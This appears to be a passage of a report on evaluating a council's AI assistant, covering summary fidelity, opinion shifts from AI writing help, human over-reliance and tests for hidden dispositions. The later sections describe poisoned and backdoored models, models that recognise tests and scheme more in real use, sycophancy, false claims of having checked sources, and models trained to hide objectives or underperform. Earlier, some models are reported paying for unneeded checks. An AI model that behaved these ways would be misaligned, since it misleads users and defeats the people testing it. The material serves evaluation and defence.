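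The evidence is limited because a trained program did the scoring, and its scores correlated only moderately (about 0.48) with human ratings. General-purpose language models were worse at scoring, so here too a person should read a sample of the scored messages and check the scores.

### When the assistant changes the sender's mind

A drafting assistant can change what the sender means to say, although we have so far assumed that this meaning is fixed before the AI gets involved. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model that the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side.

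People who received the model's suggestions were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for the side those suggestions supported. Convenience explains part of this, since the effect was largest among those who wrote fastest, but it also appeared among people who took four to six minutes to write five sentences. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose suggestions favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Even when the suggestions went against their own opinion, only 30% of people said they were unbalanced.

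The researchers chose a strong bias to see what was possible, so the experiment does not show that ordinary assistants shift opinions this much. It also measured attitudes shortly after writing, and the shift may have faded. But *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two further experiments, with 2,582 people, in which attitudes on other subjects also moved towards the AI's position, mostly without people noticing the bias. The issues included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

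*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this happens. People who write with AI suggestions spend less effort recalling ideas and more on evaluating and developing what the AI offers. They may therefore never think of an idea that the AI doesn't offer.

A test that relies on the sender's approval can miss an assistant's influence on what the sender thinks, because she will truthfully say that its draft expresses her view. An assessor can avoid this problem by asking her to write down her main points before she sees any AI text.

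Approval is also a weak check when the sender's opinion has not changed. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs giving their political opinions. An AI then wrote its own version of each, and the writers had to edit it until it reflected their view. They changed only 23% of these versions, usually slightly, and preferred the AI's paragraph to their own 63% of the time.

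More than 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. With AI, the same writers seemed better informed, more confident, more optimistic and less angry. They also seemed more extreme, by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale. The distortion was smaller, but still present, when the AI had a full paragraph to work from. Most writers said they would not want AI to make their political views seem more extreme, yet they approved text that did.

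The study measured distortion against what people had written themselves, and some people write badly. In just over half the cases where writers preferred the AI's version, they said it reflected their opinion better. An assistant that helps someone explain a complicated grievance may convey her meaning more faithfully even though the text moves further from her own words. This can justify changes that make a message clearer, but it is hard to justify a change that the writers said they did not want in the same way.

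Warnings did not help, and neither did instructing the AI to preserve the writer's position. Generating several drafts and using a trained program to select the one closest to the writer's position roughly halved the added extremity, but the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI's text fell from 59% to 49%. A supplier that judges its product by customer satisfaction would therefore have a reason not to use the more faithful method.

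The loss of anger may matter more to the council than the increase in extremity. An official deciding which of 40 damp flats to inspect first may take a letter's tone as a sign of urgency. If a resident's assistant makes her letter friendlier and the council's assistant then condenses it, she may seem mildly inconvenienced when she is desperate.

### When readers suspect AI

Readers judge the writer as well as the message, and what they believe about AI can change that judgement. When nobody mentions AI, readers seem to judge writers as if they had written without it. Participants in *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) formed almost the same impressions of senders when AI wasn't mentioned as when they knew the senders hadn't used it. In a game with small real payments, Röttger and colleagues found that readers who had not been told about AI entrusted about 1.6p more, out of 20p, to writers who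 had used it.

The advantage reverses when readers know that a message came from AI. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, people judged senders much more harshly once they were certain of this. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) also found that disclosure made writers seem less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable, especially in emotional and personal messages. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people rated the same news articles more favourably when they believed that a human had written them.

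Some of this suspicion is reasonable. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) finds that people regard a message labelled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. A warm apology tells us less about its sender if a program wrote it. But a statement that a child uses a wheelchair is just as important whoever chose the words, and an official would be wrong to discount it because the prose sounds artificial.

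Readers may also distrust people who have not used AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes a "Replicant Effect", in which trust falls when readers believe that some texts come from AI and others do not. A council's inbox now contains both. A resident who worked hard on a formal letter may lose credibility because it resembles a chatbot's. If she did use an AI assistant, saying so may hurt her credibility more than not mentioning it.

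The council should tell officials that AI wrote the summaries, but this label could add to the problem, because officials might wrongly extend their suspicion of AI to the residents. The assessor can test for this by giving two groups of officials the same summaries, labelling them as AI-written for only one group, and asking both groups how credible and urgent each resident's case seems.

### A fidelity test for the council's letters

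The assessor could test the whole route with 150 letters that mention illness or disability. (All figures here are invented.) The test would work as follows:

1. Before seeing a summary, each resident lists what they are asking for, why, and which facts the official must not miss.
2. An official reads only the assistant's summary, then writes down what the resident wants and what should affect the decision.
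3. A second official does the same after reading the full letter.
4. A marker compares both accounts with the resident's list and records each point as kept, altered or missing, along with anything added.
5. The resident reads both accounts, without knowing which is which, and says what is wrong with them.

The second official provides a fair comparison, because people who read whole letters miss things too. If the health problem is missing from 3 accounts based on summaries and 6 based on full letters, the assistant has done no worse on this point, though the difference is too small to show that it is better. If 150 of the 500 weekly letters mention such a problem, 3 omissions would mean that it is missed for about three families a week. The method used earlier for accuracy gives an upper bound on the omission rate of about 5%, or eight families a week.

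The marker should report critical facts separately, as with deadlines in the accuracy test. Otherwise a summary that keeps nine of ten points but leaves out the wheelchair would score 90%.

Residents who volunteer probably write more clearly than those who do not, so the assessor should also recruit through advice centres. For letters in other languages, a bilingual reader needs to compare the original with what the official understood. Translating the summary back is a weaker check, because an ambiguous word can be wrong in the summary and still come out right in the original language.

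A smaller test can measure consistency. The assessor has the assistant summarise 30 of the letters ten times each, with the settings it will use in practice. If only seven of a letter's ten summaries mention a wheelchair, whether an official learns about it depends partly on luck. If officials can question the assistant about a letter, the assessor should also ask about things the letter does not mention, such as whether the family has a car, and accept only the answer that the letter does not give this information.

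Once the system is in use, the council could show residents each summary before an official reads it, as LAAC's developers recommend for their records. The experience of Röttger and colleagues suggests that residents would catch few errors if they were only given a button marked "approve". They might catch more if asked a specific question, such as "Does this mention everyone in your home who is ill or disabled?" For facts this important, the council could avoid the summary by adding a box to its online form and passing the resident's own words straight to the official.

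## Measuring whether people rely on it to the right degree

Tenants can avoid harm from the council assistant's wrong answers by checking them before acting, but they get no benefit from right answers they ignore. The assessor therefore has to study the people who use the assistant as well as the assistant itself. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following a system when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

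A system's score when tested alone can be a poor guide to how well people do with its help. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes a medical study by Bean and colleagues with 1,298 members of the public. Language models working alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their usual sources. The models are now old, but a more accurate one might not close the gap, because much of the trouble arose in the conversation between person and model.

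### What people say about their trust

The easiest way to study reliance is to ask people whether they trust the system. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared what participants said about relying on an AI with how often they followed its advice. The correlation was 0.425, so what people said accounted for only about 18% (0.425 squared) of the variation in how often they followed the advice.

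Even a perfect correlation between stated trust and reliance would not show that people rely on a system appropriately, since someone could say she trusts it completely and then follow all its advice, good and bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, points out that people may express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. Conversely, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system, which fits Nguyen's point that general doubts can coexist with an unquestioning attitude.

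Satisfaction is also a poor measure. In an experiment on choosing a car, which Blanchard and colleagues also describe, people enjoyed searching with a language model more than with a conventional search engine even when their decisions were less accurate, so a supplier's customer ratings would have been misleading.

Surveys are more useful for showing how many people might be exposed to a problem. As noted earlier, 75% of those who had used AI for factual questions said they trusted the answers. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports an Ipsos survey of a British sample in which 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a reply, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for Google's AI Mode. The survey was part of a study by the AOP, a trade body for online publishers, whose members lose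 readers and advertising when people don't click. That interest doesn't make the figures wrong, but they describe what people say they would do with links to news sites, and a tenant worried about her home may behave differently.

The same survey suggests that people judge an answer by the source it names. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports that more than 90% of people who completely trusted the cited source trusted the answer, compared with around 10% of those who completely distrusted the source. This finding also suits publishers, who would like AI companies to pay for their work. The council's assistant will cite the council's own pages, so if the finding is right, residents who trust the council may believe a wrong answer because of the link below it, without opening the link.

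### Scepticism, checking and reliance

Blanchard and colleagues separate three things that studies often merge. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification is comparing the answer with another source, which a person may try and fail to do. Reliance is letting the answer affect a decision.

Suppose the assistant tells a tenant that she has 28 days to appeal when she has 21. She may doubt the answer but act on it anyway because the phone line is closed until Monday. She may check the council's page on appeals, misread it and become more confident in the wrong answer. Or she may ignore the answer because she dislikes chatbots, without noticing the error. If the assessor records only whether she used the wrong date, the last case looks like a success and the first two look like the same failure. But in the first case she needs a source she can check while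 the phone line is closed, and in the second she needs a clearer page.

Nearly all the studies in the review measured reliance, but few measured scepticism directly. Records of what people do on screen can provide some of the missing evidence. In one of the studies, Liu and colleagues planted plausible falsehoods in a language model's replies and logged how 77 people used the replies. Those who relied on the model too much often copied whole paragraphs and skipped reading the task first. Some hesitated over a falsehood but accepted it anyway, so scepticism alone did not stop them from relying on it.

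People might also be more sceptical about some subjects than others, for example by taking more care over a legal deadline than over a recycling day. This would help the council, but nobody knows whether residents do it without being told, because none of the studies in the review compared different subjects within one experiment.

### Answering twice

To find out whether advice changed someone's mind, researchers usually have people answer a question, show them the AI's answer, and then let them answer again. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this kind of design. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, provide two rates for analysing the results:

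- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which people switch to the right answer, out of all those in which they were wrong at first and the advice was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which people keep the right answer, out of all those in which they were right at first and the advice was wrong.

Both rates leave out cases where a person's first answer matches the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that nobody can tell in those cases whether the person relied on the AI or would have given the same answer anyway. Counting how often people's final answers match the AI's advice mixes the two.

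Here is an invented result for council officials who answer 200 questions about housing rules:

| First answer | Assistant's advice | Cases | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 130 | 130 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 30 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

The officials accepted good advice in 30 of 40 cases (75%) but resisted bad advice in only 8 of 20 (40%). They overrelied on the assistant, giving up 12 correct answers because it contradicted them. An assessor who compared only their accuracy before and after the advice would miss this and report a success, since accuracy rose from 75% to 84%.

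Making the officials more sceptical in general could make their decisions worse. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance confuses how often people follow advice with how well they can tell good advice from bad. In the example, the assistant is right in 40 of the 60 disagreements. An official who could not tell which 40 would do best by always following it, and would get 170 of the 200 answers right. The officials got 168. If a warning made them follow only half of all contrary advice, good and bad alike, they would get 160.

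If the officials could always tell good advice from bad, they would get 190 right. So they would gain little from following the assistant more or less often, but a lot from help in recognising its errors. These totals count every error equally. If the 20 cases where wrong advice contradicted a right answer all concerned appeal deadlines, where errors do the most harm, the council might prefer its officials to keep their own answers, even if that meant rejecting some good advice.

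The rates are also imprecise, since eight out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 64%. The test may make people's reliance look better than it is at work, because having to answer first may make them think harder than usual. Raees and Papangelis list methods that force people to think among those that have improved reliance. The council can't use rates from published research instead, because 20 of the 22 experiments used people without relevant expertise, and seven used a simulated AI.

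### A friendly manner and a button for checking

The way a chatbot talks can affect whether people believe it. In Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify*, 477 people tried what they thought was a new AI health assistant. Each person chose a question from a list and received a false answer, in either a more or a less conversational style. One of the answers was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

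People who received the more conversational replies found them more credible. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that people commonly assume machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgements. A conversational style makes people less likely to think of the machine that way, so they have one less reason to doubt it.

The researchers also varied what people could do about a doubtful answer. Some had no way to check it, and others saw a small icon warning that it might be wrong. A third group had to click a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer, and a fourth could choose whether to click it. The icon did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button. Nearly half of those who had the choice clicked it.

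People who chose to click may already have been more suspicious, but this can't explain the result for people who were required to click. A bigger limitation is that every answer was false, so a button that made people doubt everything would have done just as well as one that helped them recognise errors. The experiment also measured how credible people found the answers, not what they would have done about their health. The council should test a similar button on both right and wrong answers to see whether residents still believe the right ones.

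### Explanations that persuade

Suppliers often offer explanations as a way to help users judge an answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with 125 people who had finished high school. Each judged a language model's answers to eight hard exam problems in maths, physics and chemistry, knowing enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Half the answers were wrong, and people earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. They fell into five groups of 25, which saw different things alongside the answer:

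| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| The model's full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| A summary of that text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning texts and one-sided arguments increase false trust, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures do not support this well. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and this share was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation. The last column of the table subtracts the second percentage from the first to measure how well people told right answers from wrong ones. By this measure,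 people who saw any kind of explanation did better than those who saw none, and those who saw the full reasoning text did as well as those who saw arguments on both sides.

The groups were also small. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers in total, so differences of less than about 14 points could easily be chance, and the real margin is wider because each person judged several answers. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by only 4 points, which is within that margin. Arguments on both sides are promising, but this experiment does not establish that they work better than other explanations.

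Other studies give firmer reasons for caution. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a trade-off between the two rates defined earlier, as explanations that included examples made people more willing to accept good advice but less able to resist bad advice. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while cited sources were associated with less reliance on wrong ones. They suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may only make it feel complete.

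Asking people whether an explanation helped would not show whether they rely on the system to the right degree. In the study by Palod and colleagues, when people called the full reasoning text helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of the answers, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct.

False trust also depends on how often the system is wrong, so an assessor should be careful when comparing it between systems. It was 43.9% for people who saw a one-sided argument. If 95% of the answers had been right and these people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, it would have been about 4%, even though they would have been no better at spotting errors.

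### Labels and warnings

A label can only change how people use a text if they notice it. *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source*, an experiment by König and colleagues in Germany, tested a label on short texts about nutrition, all written by ChatGPT and checked by a nutritional scientist. Half the versions included a sentence naming ChatGPT as the writer, and the others gave no source. The main analysis included 774 people, according to Hedrih's *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*. Of those whose text carried the label, 59% said afterwards that it had given no source, and only about a third could say that AI had written it.

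The label made no statistically significant difference to how trustworthy people found the text or whether they intended to act on it. Most people also left out the label's information when they passed on what they had read. Of 569 participants who summarised the text in a message to a friend, 17 mentioned AI.

Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle, in *The Effects of Assumed AI vs. Human Authorship*, found that a label did matter. Among 734 people who read a science article written by GPT, those told that an AI had written it found it less credible than those told that a human had. The difference was 0.36 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen reader from the "human" group would rate the article higher than one from the "AI" group about 60% of the time. The studies may disagree because König and colleagues compared an AI label with no label, and naming a human author may itself add credibility.

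Neither result shows that labels help people catch errors. The German texts were accurate, so readers who trusted them were right to. A label that lowers belief in true and false statements equally would not improve anyone's judgement.

General warnings have also had little effect in studies. *Always Check Important Information!* reports three experiments in which the type of disclaimer made no difference to how people perceived AI-written scientific texts. Blanchard and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. They find it more promising to tell people specifically where a system tends to fail, which helped people detect errors on three kinds of task. The council could replace "AI can make mistakes" with "This assistant sometimes gets appeal deadlines wrong. Check yours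 here", if its accuracy test confirms this.

### When the recipient is another AI

Sometimes no person will read the assistant's answer. A resident might ask her own AI system to find out her appeal deadline and fill in the form, and that system would have to decide whether to rely on the council's assistant. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven language models on decisions of this kind. In each of its 324 scenarios, a model works with an imperfect partner and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a task, pay for a check or take over. The rules state the costs and the chances of failure, so the researchers could calculate which choice had the lowest expected cost.

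The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made all three decisions correctly in 96.9% of the scenarios, and the weakest did so in 56.5%. In 74 scenarios, a model could pay to test one of two partners before work began, and in 32 of these the test was not worth paying for. Claude Sonnet 5 paid for one in 29 of the 32, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Across all the models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary tests could not have reduced later costs. Some models also skipped tests that were worth paying for. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 8 of the other 42 scenarios.

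In one scenario, six of the seven models chose a check that cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. A model can therefore be too cautious, while much of the research on people concerns too little caution.

Gemini and Sonnet correctly chose a safer contract for a partner that had failed than for one that had succeeded, but for both partners they chose more protection than the situation justified. When given the exact probabilities, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones, so it still made five. Attaching a reliability figure to an assistant's answers therefore doesn't guarantee that the system receiving them will use the figure well.

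These results probably overstate how well the models would do in ordinary use, because the scenarios state rules that a system would normally have to work out. For example, a message from the council's assistant would not include the probability that its deadline is wrong. The researchers also ran each scenario only once per model. An assessor can still use the design by giving another AI system right and wrong answers from the assistant, then recording when that system checks them against the published rule and what it finally puts on the form.

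### What to measure in the council's pilot

The officials' two jobs need different tests. For questions about housing rules, they can answer twice, as in the example, and the assessor can calculate both rates. That won't work for summaries, because an official has no opinion about a letter before reading anything about it. The assessor could instead give 20 officials 20 old letters each, using closed cases so that no resident comes to harm. The officials see summaries, with the full letters one click away. The assessor has altered or removed an important fact in a quarter of the summaries. Here is an invented result:

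| What the official does | 100 faulty summaries | 300 sound summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Says afterwards that she doubted the summary | 25 | 75 |
| Opens the letter | 20 | 60 |
| Finds the fault | 16 | None to find |
| Makes the right decision despite the fault | 15 | Does not apply |

Officials who open a letter usually find what is wrong with its summary. But they open 20% of letters whether the summary is faulty or sound, so they aren't picking out the summaries that need checking. If most of the faults are omissions, this is to be expected, because a summary that leaves out a wheelchair looks the same as one about a family without a wheelchair. A general warning would only make officials open more letters of both kinds. A rule to open the letter in every case about rehousing a family would direct their effort to where an omission does most harm.

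The assessor should ask about doubts only after each decision, because asking earlier would make people more suspicious. Estimating a rate near 40% to within 10 points takes about 90 independent cases, which is a reason to plant many faults. But officials who notice a fault in one of every four summaries will read more carefully than they would at their desks, so the council could plant faults in a smaller share of summaries and run the test for longer.

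For residents, the assessor could recruit volunteers, including some through advice centres, and ask them to deal with an imaginary eviction letter. One group uses the assistant, which gives some of them a wrong deadline, and another uses only the council's web pages. The assessor records who opens the link to the rule, who notices the error, and what date each person writes down, then corrects any false information before they leave. The assessor could also ask how much they trust the assistant, mainly to see whether their answers predict any of this behaviour.

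Once the service is live, the council can log how often residents open the source link, without recording who they are. It should keep separate figures for recycling days and appeal deadlines because, under the thresholds worked out earlier, residents can use a much less accurate answer about recycling without checking it. It may be sensible for few people to check their recycling day, but the same figure for appeal deadlines would be alarming.

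Officials and residents may become less careful as they get used to the assistant. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have seldom studied how reliance develops over time, so the council should repeat the tests after three months, with new letters and new faults.

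## Testing for dispositions that ordinary use does not reveal

Suppose the council's assistant has summarised 26,000 letters in its first year, and officials have found no fault in its summaries. (All figures about the council are invented.) This record fits an assistant that summarises every letter faithfully. It also fits one that tones down any complaint about its supplier, provided none of the letters contained such a complaint. The two assistants would have produced the same summaries, but they have different dispositions because they would treat such a complaint differently.

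Training can produce such a disposition even if nobody taught it directly. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on recipes. A fifth were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The trained model gave no misaligned (harmful or malicious) answers to the standard test questions. One of these questions came from a user bored on a road trip. When the researchers changed the road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

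Further training in good behaviour can hide a disposition instead of removing it. Researchers trained models to write insecure code, then trained them on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt contained cues that resembled the code training.

Dubiński and colleagues call their experiments small-scale and artificial, so we can't infer from the results how common such dispositions are in commercial products. But the results show that a clean record can depend on which questions people happened to ask. A tester who had seen the recipes would think to ask about fishing, but a buyer rarely knows what the training data contained.

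### One prompt in a million

If a behaviour appears in response to one prompt in a million, the chance of seeing it at least once in n random tests is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ.

For 10,000 tests this is about 1%, so an assessor who ran that many would have a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

| Random tests | Chance of seeing the behaviour at least once |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
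| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% |

The last row is the 3/n rule from the accuracy test, read the other way round.

A behaviour this rare may not matter much to one council. If residents ask 200,000 questions a year, it would appear about once every five years. But companies run the same models for many other users, and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the traffic of deployed models at billions of queries a day. One billion queries would produce the behaviour about 1,000 times. Rarity also doesn't protect against someone who knows the trigger, because that person can use it every time.

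Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, found a way to get more information out of a small test. An ordinary test records only whether each query produced the bad behaviour. Jones and colleagues estimated the probability p that each query would produce it, even when p was tiny, and then tracked how the highest p rose as the number of queries grew. They found that −ln of the highest p tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of queries rises tenfold.

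In an invented example, the worst of 100 queries produces the behaviour with a probability p of 0.001%, and the worst of 1,000 with a p of 0.01%. The tenfold increase in queries has multiplied −ln p by 0.8, from 11.5 to 9.2. If each of the next three tenfold increases does the same, −ln p falls to 4.7 for the worst of a million queries, which is a p of about 0.9%. From a test of 1,000 queries in which nothing went wrong, evaluators could therefore predict that somebody among a million users will probably send a query that produces the behaviour about once in 110 attempts.

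In a test that used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of forecasts about requests for dangerous information were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Forecasts of the worst query were too low about a third of the time. The method assumes that the test queries resemble those that users will send, and that risk rises gradually from ordinary queries to the worst one. If only one exact password triggered a behaviour, every other query could look perfectly safe, leaving no trend to extend.

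### What the backdoor theorem proves

A dishonest supplier could build in such a password on purpose. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays a company to train a program for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to get anyone's application approved by changing a few digits. The bank can test the program on any number of ordinary applications and still find that it works well.

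They first show that a dishonest trainer can put a backdoor like this into any classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, and that no efficient test of the program's answers will find it. The proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The program behaves normally unless its input carries a valid signature, so the bank would have to forge one to set off the backdoor. The result assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they do, but much of modern cryptography depends on it.

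Someone who could read the program itself might find this backdoor. The second result covers that case, but only for two simple kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer of randomly chosen features. For these, no efficient method can tell a network with a backdoor from one without, even given all of its internal values and training data. One version of the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The other assumes that it is hard to find a tightly connected group hidden in a large random network. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

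Neither theorem implies that ordinary models contain backdoors. Both describe what a dishonest trainer could do, not how many trainers are dishonest. They cover classifiers, not systems that write text, though it is hard to see why a text-writing system would be safer. They also don't show that accidental dispositions are undetectable. No secret key protected the link between fish and malice, so a tester who happened to mention the sea could have found it.

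Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, narrows the threat further. Kaneko proves that attackers who can slip bad examples into the training data but cannot touch the training program can't get cryptographic protection for their trigger. If a certain number of labelled examples taught the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with the same number can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. But the defender needs both examples of the trigger and full access to the model, and a council would have neither.

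The council therefore cannot use testing to clear a supplier it has reason to distrust, but testing can still find many of the faults that an honest supplier would want to know about.

### Probing for flattery, slant and deception

A behavioural probe puts a system in a situation where a particular disposition should show. Researchers have written large sets of these probes. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), for example, tested 24 models in 904 scenarios designed to reveal behaviours such as dishonesty and manipulation.

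The council could test for political slant with 200 old letters. The assessor makes two versions of each letter, identical except for a sentence that says whether the writer supports or opposes the party that runs the council. The AI summarises both versions, and a marker who sees only the summaries judges which one makes the case sound more urgent, or whether they are equal. If the marker sees a difference in 40 pairs, and 30 of those favour the party's supporters, chance is a poor explanation, because without any slant the 40 should split about evenly.

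A similar method works for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they seem to want to hear. The assessor asks about the appeal deadline with no hint, with a correct hint and with a wrong one. The assessor should try hints phrased as questions ("Have I got 28 days?") and as statements ("I've got 28 days, so I'll send it next week"), because the phrasing can affect the result. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, in which sycophancy scores differed by 24 percentage points between prompts phrased as questions and other prompts.

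Deception is harder to test because the assessor has to know what information the system had. Logs can help. If the assistant tells a resident that it has checked the housing page, and the log shows that it never opened the page, the statement is false whatever the deadline turns out to be. One such statement could be a mistake, but it would be much more worrying if there were a pattern of them and they always made the assistant look more careful than it was.

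Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, warns against reading too much into small differences. Kaplan first compares two samples of answers from the same unchanged model, so any difference between them is noise. The council could do the same by having the assistant summarise one version of each letter twice.

Kaplan also found that a probe may give different results under different settings. He trained two small models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. The answers of Llama 3.1 8B got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Qwen3.5-9B can write out its reasoning before it answers, and with this feature on, its answers barely changed until the harmful share reached 90%. With the feature off, the same trained model's answers also got steadily worse. A supplier might switch reasoning off to save money, and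 the council would then learn very little from tests run with it on.

### When a system recognises the test

A probe is only informative if the system behaves the same way in the test as in use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, where the score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5. In each company's family of models, the newest scored highest.

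Models sometimes mention in their reasoning that they may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Counting these remarks can miss cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe Anthropic's measurements of internal activity in a model, which suggested that it recognised a test in about 26% of problems on a coding test and 16% on a test of destructive behaviour, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

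Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test, not whether they behave differently as a result. The best evidence that recognising a test can change behaviour comes from work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. As Vishwarupe and colleagues describe it, training against covert behaviour reduced that behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation. Covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed reasoning about being tested and decreased when they introduced it. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the test.

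However, Kaplan cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and his own most test-like probes showed as much drift as his other probes. The findings may disagree because the studies measured different things. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), based on 37 open models, argues that a safety claim is misleading unless it specifies which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

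The size of the effect can decide whether a system passes. In an example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5% of tests and the limit is 10%, so it seems to pass. But if being tested lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the model schemes 25% of the time in real use. Vishwarupe and colleagues also prove that averaging more results does not help. They compare two imaginary systems, one that always behaves well in tests and never in use, and another that behaves well half the time in both. Both score 50% over an equal mix of test and real conditions.

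If a model appears to recognise that it is being tested, some testers now treat that as a reason to withhold a verdict. Kaplan mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment for this reason. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a method that tests whether models will sabotage safety research and measures how often they recognise that they are being tested.

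The council has an advantage here over a specialist laboratory because it can test the assistant with real old letters, sent through the same channel as new ones. The assistant then has little to tell it that a letter is a test. This works well for detecting slant and sycophancy in everyday cases. It works less well for rare triggers, because the test letters have to be unusual, which can make them easier to recognise.

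### Audits with a planted fault

Researchers test how well auditors find hidden dispositions by planting one in a model and seeing who discovers it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues in which three of four teams identified a hidden objective that the organisers had trained into a model. In another exercise, by Taylor and colleagues, testers who could only exchange text with the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

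Human teams can play this game only once per model, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI auditor, which can start afresh each time. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They trained the models not to admit these behaviours. The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

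With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, in which a second model generated many varied texts for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The hardest group had learned its behaviour from example conversations and then received the more effective kind of training against confessing. The auditor succeeded with this group only 22.2% of the time across all the tools.

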